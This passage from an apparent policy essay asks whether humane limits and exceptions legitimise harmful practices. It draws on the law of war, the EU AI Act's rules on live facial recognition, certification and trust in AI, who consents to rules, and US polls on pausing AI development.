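Tinkler rejects the claim that the law of war only repeats what armies would do anyway. The 1977 definition of indiscriminate attacks went well beyond military practice at the time and now binds all states. Tinkler accepts that military needs have usually come first, and warns that humanitarians who exaggerate how humane the law is help armies win acceptance for conduct those humanitarians deplore. Similarly, calling a weak AI law a guarantee of safety could do more to legitimise risky models than the law itself does.

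In his book *Humane*, the historian Samuel Moyn extended the criticism to the American war on terror. He argues that making war less brutal can make it easier to continue, because voters who see fewer atrocities have less reason to demand peace. In a 2021 Tocqueville 21 forum on the book, also titled *Humane*, he concludes that people must oppose force itself as well as brutality. In a reply published by Lawfare, he adds that the legal rules on capturing and detaining enemies helped lead President Obama to kill them from the air instead. If he is right, this is a case of displacement, in which rules on one practice encourage another.

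*Oh the Humanity*, a review of the book in Just Security, argues that Moyn gives too little weight to technology, because drones and precise missiles made a long war with few American casualties possible regardless of what lawyers said. The review also points out that early codes of war protected civilians partly to make armies more effective, since soldiers who attacked civilians were often of little use to their commanders.

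The previous section's moral hazard formula shows how large Moyn's effect would have to be to cancel out the civilian lives saved by humane rules. If the rules cut civilian deaths per strike by 80%, the number of strikes would have to rise fivefold. A war that lasts for decades could produce such an increase. But one would have to show that public acceptance of humane methods prolonged the war, and its effect is hard to separate from those of the fear of terrorism and the low cost of drones. Moyn also counts the domination of other countries as a harm in itself, which the formula leaves out.

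The most convincing reply is that limits protect people when a ban fails. The UN Charter has prohibited aggressive war since 1945, but states still fight wars. The Geneva Conventions give prisoners and wounded soldiers some protection in those wars, including ones that one side started illegally. A government can therefore ban an activity and still set rules for people who break the ban. Legitimation is a greater danger when the rules replace the ban, as many campaigners feared the CCW's failed 2011 protocol on cluster munitions would do.

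### The European ban on live facial recognition

The EU's AI Act provides a civilian test of this argument. Article 5 prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, where cameras scan passers-by and software compares their faces with a watch list. But it allows the practice when it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
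- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder or armed robbery, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the data. An exception applies only if the member state has passed its own law to permit it.

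The European Parliament had voted in June 2023 for a ban without these exceptions, but governments insisted on them in the final negotiations. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, complained that the EU had taken a first step towards legalising live facial recognition across the continent. Critics also feared that once a city had bought the cameras and software for rare emergencies, police would find more reasons to use them. The Act treats searches of recorded video as high-risk but does not ban them.

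Defenders can answer that the Act authorises nothing. Under its recitals, police need a separate legal basis to process the data, and any country may keep a complete ban. Earlier EU law let police process biometric data when strictly necessary, if national law provided for it. The Act added a list of crimes and a specific approval procedure, so on paper it narrowed what governments could permit.

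Events since then give each side some support. In July 2025 police in Frankfurt began using live facial recognition around the main railway station, under a state law that permits it for purposes like those in the Act. The critics had predicted this, although the state government might have wanted the system anyway. In Hungary, a law of March 2025 let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, including Pride marches. Attending a march is not one of the 16 kinds of crime, so opponents could argue that live use would break EU law. The Hungarian police could reply that comparing photographs afterwards is not live recognition, and the Act treats recorded images less strictly.

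The practice can evidently spread without a special rule to legitimise it. In Britain, where the Act does not apply, London's police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. Parliament had passed no law specifically about the technology, and the police relied on general policing powers.

Whether an exception legitimises a practice therefore depends on what would be lawful without it. In Germany, police generally need a specific law before they can interfere with privacy on this scale, so having no law works much like a ban, and a list of exceptions can authorise the practice. In Britain, police could start without a specific law, so the same list would have restricted them. Frontier AI is closer to the British case, since developers in most countries can train and release a model without permission. A licensing law with generous exceptions would still reduce that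 freedom.

### Whether regulation makes people trust AI

Regulation could still give AI more empirical legitimacy by reassuring the public. A company whose model had passed a government test would certainly advertise it. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 70% thought AI regulation was necessary, but only 43% considered existing laws and safeguards adequate. Such surveys also tend to find that people who consider the safeguards adequate trust AI more. This does not prove that safeguards create trust, since trusting people may be more inclined to believe in both the technology and the law.

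Better evidence comes from a 2023 experiment in which Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues showed 302 people descriptions of AI systems with and without a certification label, which indicated that an auditor had checked the system. The label increased people's trust in the systems and their willingness to use them. The effect was stronger where a mistake would have serious consequences.

A label differs from a law, and the participants judged short descriptions, not products they relied on. But the result suggests that official approval could raise trust most in the uses where misplaced trust is most dangerous. This is good if the auditor's tests are reliable, but if they are weak, people may supervise the system less and be worse off than if they had stayed suspicious. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that a model had passed a demanding inspection and others that its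 developer had certified it. If both groups trusted the model equally, that would suggest that a weak law can confer as much legitimacy as a strong one.

### Who has to agree to a rule

People may judge a rule by who took part in making it. The smaller states behind the landmine and cluster munition bans had a good claim to speak for the victims, since many of these states had minefields on their own land. The great powers never consented to the treaties, but the treaties do not bind them. They can complain only about the shaming, which is meant to influence them without their consent.

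Such rules sometimes gain wider authority later. Petrova notes that before the Second World War, states mostly adopted the laws of war by majority, and some great powers refused to ratify the results. Many of those rules eventually became customary law, which binds states that never signed. But a state that consistently objects to a new custom from the start can usually escape it, so the great powers could resist a future ban on autonomous weapons by objecting early and consistently.

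Armed groups have an even better reason to say that nobody consulted them, because only states negotiate treaties. Since 2000 the organisation Geneva Call has invited such groups to sign their own pledge against anti-personnel mines, and 54 had signed by September 2024. Signing lets a commander treat the rule as the group's own promise rather than an order from its enemies, though it does not prove that the group complies.

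Consensus avoids the complaint that a majority imposed the rule, but it lets the least willing governments set the terms, as they did at the CCW's 2026 review conference. Rosert and Sauer argue that the CCW uses consensus by tradition, not because the law requires it, and suggest majority voting instead. Majority voting would produce stronger rules, but states that joined believing they had a veto would probably call those rules illegitimate and might refuse to ratify them.

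AI law raises a further problem, because the companies it governs have much of the expertise needed to write it. In the EU, for example, independent experts drafted the code of practice for general-purpose models with comments from about 1,000 participants, and the leading developers also had separate workshops with the drafters. This privileged access weakened the code's standing with campaigners, who objected to it, and still did not win every company's consent. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

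AI regulators need developers' test results and their knowledge of how models fail, so they cannot simply exclude developers the way health officials try to exclude cigarette makers. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires its members to protect health policy from the industry's commercial interests, which is reasonable for a product that governments mainly want people to stop using. AI regulators can ask developers for evidence in public without letting them make the final decision. Anthropic's leaked bill shows why that limit matters, since a developer was proposing how hard it should be for the government to block the developer's own models.

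### What the public wants

People can also defend a rule as legitimate because the public supports it. Several organisations have asked Americans about slowing or stopping AI, including the polling firm Gallup, the Pew Research Center, the research group Rethink Priorities and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

| Survey | Sample | What it asked | Result |
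|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Whether to pause some AI research | 51% in favour, 25% against |
| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 US adults | Whether the government will go too far in regulating AI or not far enough | 21% too far, 58% not far enough |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Whether to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop faster |
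| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

In the surveys, far more Americans want restraint than speed, and Gallup found large majorities for restraint among both Democrats and Republicans. The results are much less clear on whether Americans prefer harm reduction or prohibition. The 80% in Gallup's survey who chose safety rules and accepted slower progress may not want to ban anything. The Future of Life Institute's 64% includes both people who want a moratorium until AI is safe and people who never want superhuman AI, so it doesn't show how many would support a permanent ban.

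Wording can also change the size of a majority. In the same month as the Rethink Priorities survey, the polling firm YouGov found 58–61% support for a pause, depending on how it described the idea. Few of these questions mentioned possible downsides of a pause, such as later medical treatments or a smaller lead over China, and support might fall if they did. Support might also have risen since then, because all four surveys came before the AI incidents of 2026.

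A government that wrote the Statement on Superintelligence's condition about public support into law would have to set the survey question, the sample and the required majority in advance. Otherwise, whoever commissioned the survey could strongly influence when the ban ended.
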